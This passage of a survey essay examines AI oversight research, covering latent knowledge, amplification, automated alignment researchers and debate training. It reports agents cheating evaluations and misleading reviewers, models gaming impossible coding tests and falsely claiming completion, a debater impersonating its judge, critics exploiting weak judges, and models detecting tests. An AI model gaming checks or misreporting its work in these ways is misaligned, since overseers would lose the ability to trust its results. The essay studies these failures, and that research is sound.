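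*MechELK* (2026) has the same limitation. Its method finds activations that seem to carry knowledge, alters them to check that they affect the answer, and then strengthens them to bring the knowledge out. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where a model's stated answer was wrong or evasive, but calculating that percentage requires knowing the right answers. Christiano and colleagues had warned that interpretability faces its own form of the human simulator problem. If a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of a model's internals, a search for the concept may construct it instead of finding it.

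### Learning from a weaker supervisor

ARC's first strategy was to train on easy questions and hope that honesty carries over to hard ones. In *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a related hope. They trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones, with the weak model standing in for people and the strong model for a future AI system. They measured success by the share of the gap that the strong model closed:

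(strong model with weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model with correct labels − weak model).

For example, if the weak model scored 60%, and the strong model scored 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model would have closed half the gap between 60% and 90%. The strong models generally did better than their supervisors, but worse than they did with correct labels.

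This experiment bears on the human simulator problem. The weak labels contained mistakes, so a strong model could have fitted them best by copying its supervisor, mistakes included. It was often more accurate than its supervisor instead, which suggests that training doesn't always favour imitation. But the experiment tests an easier case than ARC's. People could already mark the tasks, and a weak model's mistakes may be harder to predict than human ones. A future model trained on vast amounts of human writing could be very good at predicting what people will believe.

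*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to make use of that ability. It uses the distinction between direct translators and human simulators, and trains a model with supervision of varying quality while telling it how good the supervision is. At deployment, the developer asks for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Several entrants in ARC's contest had suggested something similar in 2022, with a series of increasingly careful overseers numbered from 1 to N. ARC objected that the model might learn how the labels change with the number. Training would then provide no particular reason for it to answer truthfully when given a number far beyond N, and it might treat the number as a data-entry mistake. The same objection seems to apply to an ideal evaluator, who by definition never labelled any of the training data.

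## Using each generation of AI to align the next

Eliciting latent knowledge is hard because the model may know far more than the people questioning it. Iterated amplification was meant to prevent this gap by giving people, at every stage, assistants nearly as capable as the model they were training. The argument that this can continue indefinitely is structured like a proof by induction, and plans to have AI systems do alignment research depend on a similar argument.

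### The inductive argument

The argument has three parts:

1. The first model is trustworthy, for example because it only imitates a person doing small tasks.
2. If a model is trustworthy, a person working with several copies of it can do more than the model alone and is still trustworthy. So is the next model, which learns to imitate that group.
3. Step 2 can be repeated with each new model.

Suppose the person always has two copies of the current model and the first model is useless. The next model imitates one person, the one after that imitates a person with two assistants, and after n rounds the model imitates 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is 1,023 after ten rounds. Barnes told Filan that the ideal version of this tree is called HCH, or "humans consulting HCH", in which a person can put subquestions to copies of themselves, who can do the same. The claim is that the tree gives aligned answers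 because everyone in it is trying to give good answers.

Step 2 requires only a small gain in ability. Christiano and colleagues pointed out in the 2018 amplification paper that if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the next model still has something to learn. If each round improved performance by 10%, 25 rounds would multiply it by almost eleven.

Preserving trustworthiness is harder. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that a system made of trustworthy parts need not be trustworthy. He cited the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Because the person doesn't understand the conversation, they can't influence what the system says. Similarly, well-meaning people who each see one fragment of a problem could carry out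 a harmful plan without anyone noticing.

Christiano replied that harmful aims come from specific pressures in training, such as rewarding whatever wins approval. He hoped to build weak agents without those pressures, combine them without adding any such pressures, and repeat the process. He agreed that the scheme fails if ability can't grow that way. He thought that experiments on splitting up problems might show whether it can, but Ought's were too small to do so.

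His reply works best if each model learns purely by imitation. But according to the 2018 paper, many important applications would probably turn the group's judgements into a reward and train the next model to maximise it. The induction would then depend on the kind of training that produces reward hacking.

### What has to survive each round

People who discussed amplification also disagreed about what "trustworthy" should mean in step 2. On the broad reading, the model must be aligned, so that people are glad they ran it. On the narrow reading, it only has to make an honest effort, putting all its work into answering the question it was asked. If a planner asks for the cheapest route for a road, a model that makes an honest effort reports that route even if it crosses a well-loved park, while an aligned model would also mention the park. Honest effort is easier to define and test, but the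 usefulness of a tree of such models is limited by the questions people ask it.

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) proposes a third answer. He used "corrigible" broadly, for a system that helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. An agent with a slightly distorted copy of someone's values would normally build successors with the same distortion, but a corrigible agent would want its successors to share the person's actual preferences, even if it knew those preferences only roughly. Christiano wrote that he should have been arguing for preserving corrigibility all along.

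### Why the comparison with AlphaGo Zero is incomplete

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) treats the Go program as a model for alignment and suggests testing candidate solutions in its architecture. AlphaGo Zero repeatedly searches for better moves and then learns to imitate the search, a method known as expert iteration. Its success shows that such a loop can produce great skill, but it is weak evidence that a loop preserves a goal, because the result of each Go game corrects the network's mistaken evaluations.

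Yudkowsky described a version without this correction. Suppose a Go network chooses slightly better moves when it runs for longer. A second network learns to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, then continues from there, and so on. If the original would never have become a strong player however long it ran, neither will its successors, and nothing outside the loop will reveal the problem. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than a person thinking for an arbitrarily long time, but he considered that good enough because he expected people to reach good answers eventually.

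The toy experiments in the 2018 paper show errors building up and a way to limit them. The overseer and its assistants were slightly less accurate on each level of question than the model was on the level below, because one wrong subanswer could spoil the result. When finding the shortest path through a network, however, the overseer compared two suggestions for the next stop. It discarded any stop that wasn't directly connected to the current one, and if both were connected, it asked which was closer to the destination. When subanswers contradicted each other, it returned a question mark instead of a guess. The overseer could therefore replace a bad suggestion, but only because it could look up the connections and know they were right.

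### From training rounds to automated researchers

In 2022 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment. Researchers would build an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, then use its results to align more capable systems. The first system wouldn't have to reveal everything it knew, so it wouldn't require fully solving ELK. Leike argued that judging an idea is often easier than thinking of one, and asked what the best of a million AI-generated ideas might look like.

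OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in July 2023. According to AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the new Superalignment team had four years to align superintelligent AI. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at about human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured. Leike said that year that nobody knew how to align a vastly smarter system, but that aligning the next generation was a substantially easier problem. *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* (2023) welcomed the resources but found no reason to think the plan made the hard parts easier. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

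More recent plans divide the work into stages. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) proposes automating experimental research first, then using the automated researchers to test methods, including scalable oversight, for evaluating work that is harder to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) criticises a typical plan in which Agent N helps people align Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, Agent N+1 joins the work on Agent N+2.

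| Premise | Amplification | Leike's 2022 proposal | Plan described by Bowkis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy start | A person, or a model that imitates one on small tasks | A system aligned well enough to do useful research | An Agent 0 that is not scheming |
| Source of added ability | The person divides questions among copies | Many fast copies generate and test ideas | Agents do more of the research in each generation |
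| What people check | How to split each question and combine the answers | Whether a research proposal is good, perhaps with AI help | Research results and the overall case for safety |
| Reason to trust the next model | It imitates a trustworthy group | People can recognise good alignment work | The evidence shows a low risk of scheming |

All three plans keep the trustworthy start and the repetition, but the two research plans drop the small steps that a person can follow. In amplification, a person decides how to split each question, whereas an automated researcher might return a finished paper after days of work. Amplification also gave people a reason, at least in theory, to trust each new model, because the model imitated a group they already trusted. In the newer plans, people have to judge from the evidence whether the new model is trustworthy.

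This depends heavily on people's ability to evaluate research. Suppose that one in 1,000 ideas is sound, and that reviewers accept every sound idea and 1% of the unsound ones. From a million ideas, they accept 1,000 sound ones and 9,990 unsound ones, so about 91% of what they accept is unsound. Experts often disagree about safety proposals, so an error rate of 1% may be optimistic. Bowkis and colleagues add a condition for every generation except the last. Besides not scheming, Agent N+1 must produce research that people can assess well enough to judge Agent N+2.

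Leike's proposal doesn't name amplification as a source. It suggests ordinary human feedback and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. Christiano regards amplification as a general framework for methods that alternate between making an agent more capable and training a successor on the result, and Leike's proposal could be one of those methods. Leike had co-written a 2017 paper with Christiano on learning from human preferences, and he thanked Barnes for comments on his proposal. He surely knew about amplification, but that doesn't show it changed his plan.

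Bowkis and colleagues credit the plan they describe to Leike, Carlsmith and another 2025 proposal. But they also discuss splitting tasks into easier ones as a possible way to train the agents, and Irving and Pfau are co-authors. Their paper thus clearly still addresses amplification's question of how to supervise the work, but there is less evidence that the plan itself came from amplification. In 2017, Christiano had already connected amplification with the idea of AI systems that design their own successors.

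### Ten failures with a score

Leike's idea is now partly testable. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Leike co-wrote, AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

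*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader test, covering ten failures that public benchmarks can measure. These included deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing a method, and trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate evaluator then scored the result, and the agent tried again.

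Each method's score was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect performance that it closed. The evaluator combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero if it failed to improve on even one of them. The evaluator also rejected methods that damaged general ability. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking and 82% for deception, but only 26% for sycophancy. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

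Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety also proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. Starting some agents from the human ideas made no clear difference to the results.

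These experiments are closer to AlphaGo Zero than to amplification, because the agents can use a score to tell when they have improved. Another version of the paper, more cautiously titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The choice of benchmarks still mattered, because the improvements didn't generalise when the agents optimised only one.

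Another experiment comes close to a single step of the induction. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It could write training data but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

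That is a strong result for so little data, but the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising its score on the same kind of audit used to measure its success. The experiment also stopped after one step. Testing the induction would require using the resulting model to align a more capable one and checking whether unmeasured behaviour got worse in the process.

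The researchers confirmed cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the cheating produced a method that the team reported as a success. But the researchers confirmed these cases using Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the agents, so the 2.4% leaves out any cheating the model couldn't recognise.

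### Poor work that looks like honest work

An automated researcher can also do harm by presenting poor or unfinished work as a success. Bowkis and colleagues cite results from coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed the task. These figures don't cover tasks the models can complete, but such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder.

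If an agent admits that it failed, people can give the task to someone else, but if it pretends that a safety method works, they may rely on that method. An agent that fakes success is not trustworthy even in the narrow sense, because it is not making an honest effort.

Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to become harder to catch. Training on human approval rewards work that looks correct, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones reviewers are unlikely to notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as putting the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

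Models can already recognise many tests without such a clue. The newsletter Transformer reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated much more often than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. Astra may recognise tests more often than it mentions them, since it writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that this made its own tests less useful, since the model might behave well only because it knew it was being tested. Developers who rely on such tests to decide whether the next generation is safe could fail to notice that it has lost the property they wanted to preserve.

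### Can later generations repair earlier mistakes?

Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of preserving the property that matters, provided the previous one had it. The chance that the property survives ten generations is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and by 69 generations it falls to about 50%. At 95% per generation, the chance of surviving ten is only about 60%. For a 90% chance of surviving 100 generations, each step would have to be about 99.9% reliable. No experiment has measured the reliability of any real step, so the arithmetic shows only how reliable the steps would have to be.

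The calculation also assumes that a lost property never comes back. That is reasonable if a model is scheming, because it could sabotage work on its successor. But many mistakes are smaller, and a later generation might correct them. Christiano compared a series of corrigible systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to the side leads back to the path.

Let eₙ be the size of the error in generation n. Suppose each generation passes on a fraction c of the error it inherits and adds a new error d:

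eₙ₊₁ = c·eₙ + d.

If no generation corrects anything, c is 1 and the error after ten generations is 10d. If each generation removes half of the error it inherits, c is 1/2 and the error never exceeds 2d, however many generations follow. Imperfect systems could therefore remain close to what people want, as long as they correct errors fast enough and no single error is large enough to stop the correction.

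Later generations may correct some earlier errors. A more capable model can search old research for mistakes that its predecessor missed. Christiano also argued that a model doesn't need a detailed picture of human values to predict that people would object to being deceived, and that such predictions should get easier as models become more capable. But a model that can predict an objection may still hide what it did.

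Correcting an error also requires a way to discover it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get a safe chance to learn this way, because a company could rely on an overly optimistic assessment and deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake. A commenter in the discussion of Leike's plan, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, also sees many ways for delegation to fail. The commenter considers getting good research out of early AI systems about as important as doing the research directly, and argues for working on alignment in advance.

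Successive models may also share blind spots, since they often have similar training data and methods. Suppose five safety tests would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it only about 0.03% of the time. But if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, all five could miss it 20% of the time. Repeating the tests with a new generation of AI might not lower that figure if the new generation shares the assumption.

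## How far debate has entered the training of real models

Developers who hand alignment research to AI systems will need training rewards that those systems can't easily exploit, and debate might provide them. In the full method that Irving and colleagues proposed, two copies of a model train by debating each other over several short turns, and a human picks the winner. Whether anyone already uses debate depends on what counts as use. A research experiment may only prompt finished models to argue, while a training run uses the judge's verdicts as rewards to train a capable model. A production pipeline, which makes a model for outside users, might include one component of debate, such as an AI critic, without the rest.

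According to Quanta Magazine, language models in 2018 were too weak for researchers to try debate with them. Early attempts to train models to debate used reading comprehension questions. One such attempt at Anthropic, which Radhakrishnan described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, did not make judges significantly more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that judges did become more accurate. Their debaters had to defend assigned answers, half of them wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own.

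### The Google DeepMind training runs

An August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues compared three ways of training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. When trained only on a weaker judge's verdicts, the model learned to fool the judge. In the debate version, the same model played two roles. Alice wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, Bob wrote a critique of it, and the judge read both before voting on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, Bob's was the remaining share, and the judge stayed the same throughout. The third version used the answer key to reward correct answers directly, which showed how much the model could learn.

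| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Stays near the peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key, though that is only two percentage points. Debate's stability matters more, because a developer with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop the judge-only run.

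The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63. If Alice learns to be more persuasive and the judge now accepts 68 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.25, even though the judge still gives the right verdict 73% of the time. The coefficient fell steadily in the judge-only runs but stayed level for much longer under debate.

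The transcripts show that without Bob, the critic, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Under debate, Alice still took shortcuts but did not develop these tricks.

Slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, for stability, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. There were also few runs: four for debate, three for the judge alone and one for the answer key. The team put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledged that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

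A further experiment weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Letting Alice answer Bob's critique then raised accuracy nearly to that of the normal judge with one critique, although a rebuttal had not helped the normal judge. The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers, but she stopped following the instruction during training, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This is a mild test, since an aim acquired through training might be harder to remove than an instruction in the prompt.

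### Why Bob had a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he began to win almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues report in their summary of the work that accuracy then collapsed. If Alice loses whatever she writes, correct and incorrect solutions earn about the same reward, so training does little to favour correct ones. The team therefore limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. His private reasoning had no length limit.

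The limit kept the game balanced but did not make Bob honest. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he received more reward whenever the judge rejected them, and late in training he rarely conceded that a solution was correct. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers and announced catastrophic flaws in bold type and capitals.

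The team can tolerate some of this because it would deploy only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The team compares Bob to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so a word limit that stops Bob from bluffing can also stop him from explaining the error. Irving and colleagues had meant debaters to deal with complicated errors by narrowing the dispute over many turns, but the main DeepMind runs had only one critique and did not narrow the dispute.

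### Critics that exploit the judge

A concurrent project, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on an easier set of mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Training with a critic produced more accurate solutions than training without one. But the critic also learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed that a solution was right, then denounced it in the last turn, when the other side could no longer reply.

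Answers could improve while the judge got worse because a judge's two kinds of error affect training differently. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds reward. If the critic lowers every solution's score, correct solutions can still score slightly higher than wrong ones, and training will still favour them. It is unclear how long that lasts, and the published curves come from a single random seed.

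Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to the starting model. Qwen could already solve most of the easier problems, and they think this is why the other team weakened it by restricting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or fragments of words). But they don't claim their own set-up is immune to judge hacking. They think debate training will by default produce a critic that hacks the judge, unless something restrains the players.

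Debate rules with better theoretical guarantees may not be enough either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with prover-estimator debate. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still reported misaligned incentives.

### Does the critic have to learn?

The case for self-play is that each side improves in response to the other. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect without training a model. For each of 28 questions in coding, visual logic and formal proof, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pairing. They then calculated how accurate the winning solutions would be if each side could pick its best of several attempts. Giving a side more attempts to pick from stands in for training Alice, who writes the solutions,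 or Bob, who writes the critiques.

Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone sometimes made them less accurate. Adding a critic generally helped, but choosing the most effective critiques over ordinary ones made almost no further difference. This evidence suggests that a developer could prompt the critic without training it.

In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, by contrast, critics that did not train alongside Alice did no better than having no critic. The results may conflict because picking the best of several attempts treats each question separately, while in real training a trick that works on one question can spread to all of them. When Kenton and colleagues cut their training data to a fifth, the ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. A fixed critic can't adapt to such a trick, and an experiment that handles questions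 one at a time would not reveal the problem. Gould and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. They also gave the debaters no private reasoning, so critics sometimes raised and withdrew several false objections before reaching a real one, by which point the judge was less likely to accept it.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, again without training. In three pairs, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting correct and incorrect answers. The other two pairs gained nothing. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two problems. The critic was also allowed to agree with the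 answer, which made it more like a second examiner than an opponent.

### Critics for human raters

Critic models had come close to production use before any of these experiments. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that models were better at recognising flawed answers than at explaining what was wrong with them, and the gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. DeepMind researchers found something similar four years later. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong when trained with the answer key, but made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This result is only suggestive, because the judge may simply have been hard to persuade.

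OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model that helps human raters find errors in ChatGPT's code. To train it, workers inserted bugs into code and wrote feedback as if they had found them. They then compared several AI critiques of the same code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. People reviewing code with CriticGPT outperformed unaided reviewers 60% of the time. Raters preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring bugs.

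OpenAI said in its announcement that it was "beginning the work to integrate" critics like CriticGPT into its process for collecting human ratings. If it finished that work, CriticGPT went into production use. CriticGPT is one side of a debate at most, because it has no opponent and is rewarded according to human preferences rather than for winning. OpenAI also warned that it had trained CriticGPT on short answers and on errors confined to one place, so its training left out the dispersed flaws that worried Barnes and Christiano.

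### Critiques of critiques at DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek built a system in which one model criticises a proof and another checks the criticism. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a verifier to list the errors in a written proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward depended on how close it came to a mathematician's score:

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

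The verifier could still earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the errors. The team therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the listed errors existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Since the meta-verifier also supplied those ratings, part of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than from better critiques.

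The model that writes proofs also had to assess its own work. When it followed the required format, its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score,

where the second score requires both an accurate grade and real errors. A model that writes a worthless proof and correctly explains why gets 0.24. If it calls the same proof perfect, it gets nothing.

In the last two rounds of training, the system replaced human labels altogether. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on the errors the verifier reported. A proof received full marks only if the votes upheld none of those errors. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

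*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes DeepSeek's training as "debate-like". It does resemble debate, but DeepSeek rewards its critic for finding real errors, whereas DeepMind rewards Bob for beating Alice. DeepSeek's design removes an incentive to bluff, but it needs expert labels to get started and a meta-verifier that can recognise invented errors, which is easier in mathematics than in most subjects.

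Outsiders could use a model trained with this method. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company used the same dataset and reward method to train V3.2-Speciale, an experimental reasoning model. It released the model on 1 December through its programming interface only (DeepSeek, 2025), and United Nations University's *Inside DeepSeek's End-of-Year AI Breakthrough* gives 15 December as the end of access. DeepSeek used the main V3.2 model in its app and website. For general tasks, that model learned from a reward model that scored answers against a rubric for each prompt.

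### The missing human judge

None of these training runs used a human judge, which the 2018 proposal called for. The DeepMind team doesn't expect future runs to use one either, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. The team expects current models to judge the next generation, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

An AI judge may not respond to debate as a person would. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would score 50%. Hearing from a single advocate did not help. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from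 about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### What the laboratories have disclosed

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all worked on debate or on AI critics, but Bodkin and colleagues found no documented production use at a frontier laboratory. DeepSeek's brief release is an exception only if its combination of a critic and a checker of critics counts as debate. Google DeepMind plans to try tasks without clear right answers next. OpenAI's 2024 announcement describes the start of CriticGPT's integration, so it doesn't show whether human raters went on to use it routinely. Companies also seldom publish the full reward systems behind their main models, so a trained critic inside one could easily go unreported.

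## Clearer thinking as the product of research

Research on debate and amplification could have been worthwhile even if developers never routinely use either method, because it may have helped people think more clearly about supervising AI. Alignment researchers call this deconfusion. Nate Soares (2018), who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described it in a research update as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

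His example is infinity, which confused him as a ten-year-old. He didn't understand how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, or why subtracting infinity from both sides seemed to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Georg Cantor later compared infinite collections by pairing off their members. By this method, an endless list stays the same size when you add eight items to it, and "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer. A student can now learn this without being nearly as good a mathematician as Cantor.

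Deconfusion may produce a theorem, but Soares valued the theorem mainly as a sign of progress. For example, MIRI's work on logical induction gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. This excited him because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to do this sensibly. He didn't expect machine learning researchers to use the method. MIRI was also writing software at the time, but to test its intuitions rather than to prototype anything useful, and Soares wrote that its new algorithms would not be classifying images any time soon.

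A negative result clarifies little unless someone can explain the failure. Adam Shimi's *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021) describes having an argument that seems tight until a colleague finds a flaw. You then know that the argument fails, but you can't explain why in a way that would help anyone else. Ought's programming relay ended similarly, because nobody could tell how much to blame splitting up the work and how much to blame the players' lack of skill.

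### Five premises

For research to pay off through clarity alone, five things have to be true:

1. The field is confused about a question that matters.
2. The research reduces that confusion.
3. The clearer understanding reaches people who make decisions about AI.
4. Those people decide better because of it.
5. All this happens in time.

An account of how research will help gets weaker with every extra assumption it needs. If it needs five, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) makes the same point about MIRI's mathematical research on agents.

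They also found that people defended MIRI's agenda with four claims. The most modest is that the research produces something useful for safety. A much stronger claim is that AI can't be aligned until researchers are less confused about agency. The other two are special cases of this stronger claim. One is that alignment requires a theory exact enough to build at least one AI system that people understand. The other is that it requires a theory exact enough to predict the behaviour of any system, however it was built.

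The case for debate and amplification needs only the modest claim that people can learn from them, which doesn't require thinking alignment is otherwise hopeless. But as Rice and Manheim note, that claim is easy to defend partly because it doesn't compare the research with anything else. It gives a funder no reason to prefer debate to another project that would also have taught people something.

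### Confusion, and formalisms that miss it

Ignorance is different from confusion. Before Ought's reading sessions, nobody knew how much longer it takes to answer a question when people split it up, but everyone understood what they wanted to find out. People are confused when they change the meaning of a word halfway through an argument without noticing, or when they argue at length and never find the claim they disagree about. Soares recalls conversations in 1998 about AI risk in which serious people said the economy was already superintelligent.

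Some words, however, may never become precise. One sceptic compares trying to "deconfuse" goal-directed optimisers to trying to deconfuse the concept of a chair, which is useful in everyday life but may have no exact definition. In 2022 Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, suggested a way to choose which words to clarify. Researchers would take a plan for the whole alignment problem and play the builder and breaker game that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). If they kept getting stuck on the same vague words, such as "values" or "optimisation", they would clarify those.

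The second premise can fail even when researchers produce exact definitions, because those definitions may describe the wrong problem. Shimi, who trained in theoretical computer science, admits he made this mistake when he rushed out a mathematical definition of goal-directedness, which Wentworth pointed out was ad hoc. Shimi had also written a post arguing that he didn't need to look at how anyone would use the concept, but later decided he was wrong. He warns that once a definition exists, studying its properties feels like real work, and it is easy to forget to check whether it fits the original idea.

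As remedies, he suggests that researchers imagine their formalism has already failed and look for where it failed, or build several toy models that contradict each other. They can also start from one application and formalise only what it needs. Wentworth added in a comment that this last approach works only if they repeat it for other applications and combine the results, and that he wouldn't expect to succeed with fewer than three applications.

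Debate also has a formalism that missed the problem. The 2018 PSPACE theorem was correct, but only for debaters with unlimited computing power. Its precision seems to have helped, because the assumption was stated explicitly and anyone could question it. But it took experiments with people arguing about physics to show how much the assumption mattered.

The builder and breaker game can mislead too. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected to Demski that players tend to treat each speculative danger as a refutation, until they are considering only a tiny, contorted subset of the possible solutions. He believed that experiments could settle some of these questions. Demski answered that the builder can argue from probabilities or run a test. But he doubted that tests on today's systems reveal much about far more capable ones, and he compared extrapolating from them to guessing at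 the landscape beyond the next hill. Their unresolved disagreement affects how much we should expect to learn from worst-case research such as ELK.

### Who hears about it, and what they do

Soares uses electromagnetism as his example of how to spread an idea. Michael Faraday had good intuitions but could pass them on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. In the same update, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private by default, partly because half-formed ideas don't help outsiders much. Soares accepted that the findings would have to be shared eventually, but the third premise doesn't hold until they are.

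Debate and amplification researchers published most of their work, but publishing doesn't guarantee an audience. A reader of Owain Evans's post introducing Ought's film-review study later asked whether anyone knew what had happened and what it implied for factored cognition. One question is weak evidence, but this reader was interested enough to look and apparently couldn't find a conclusion.

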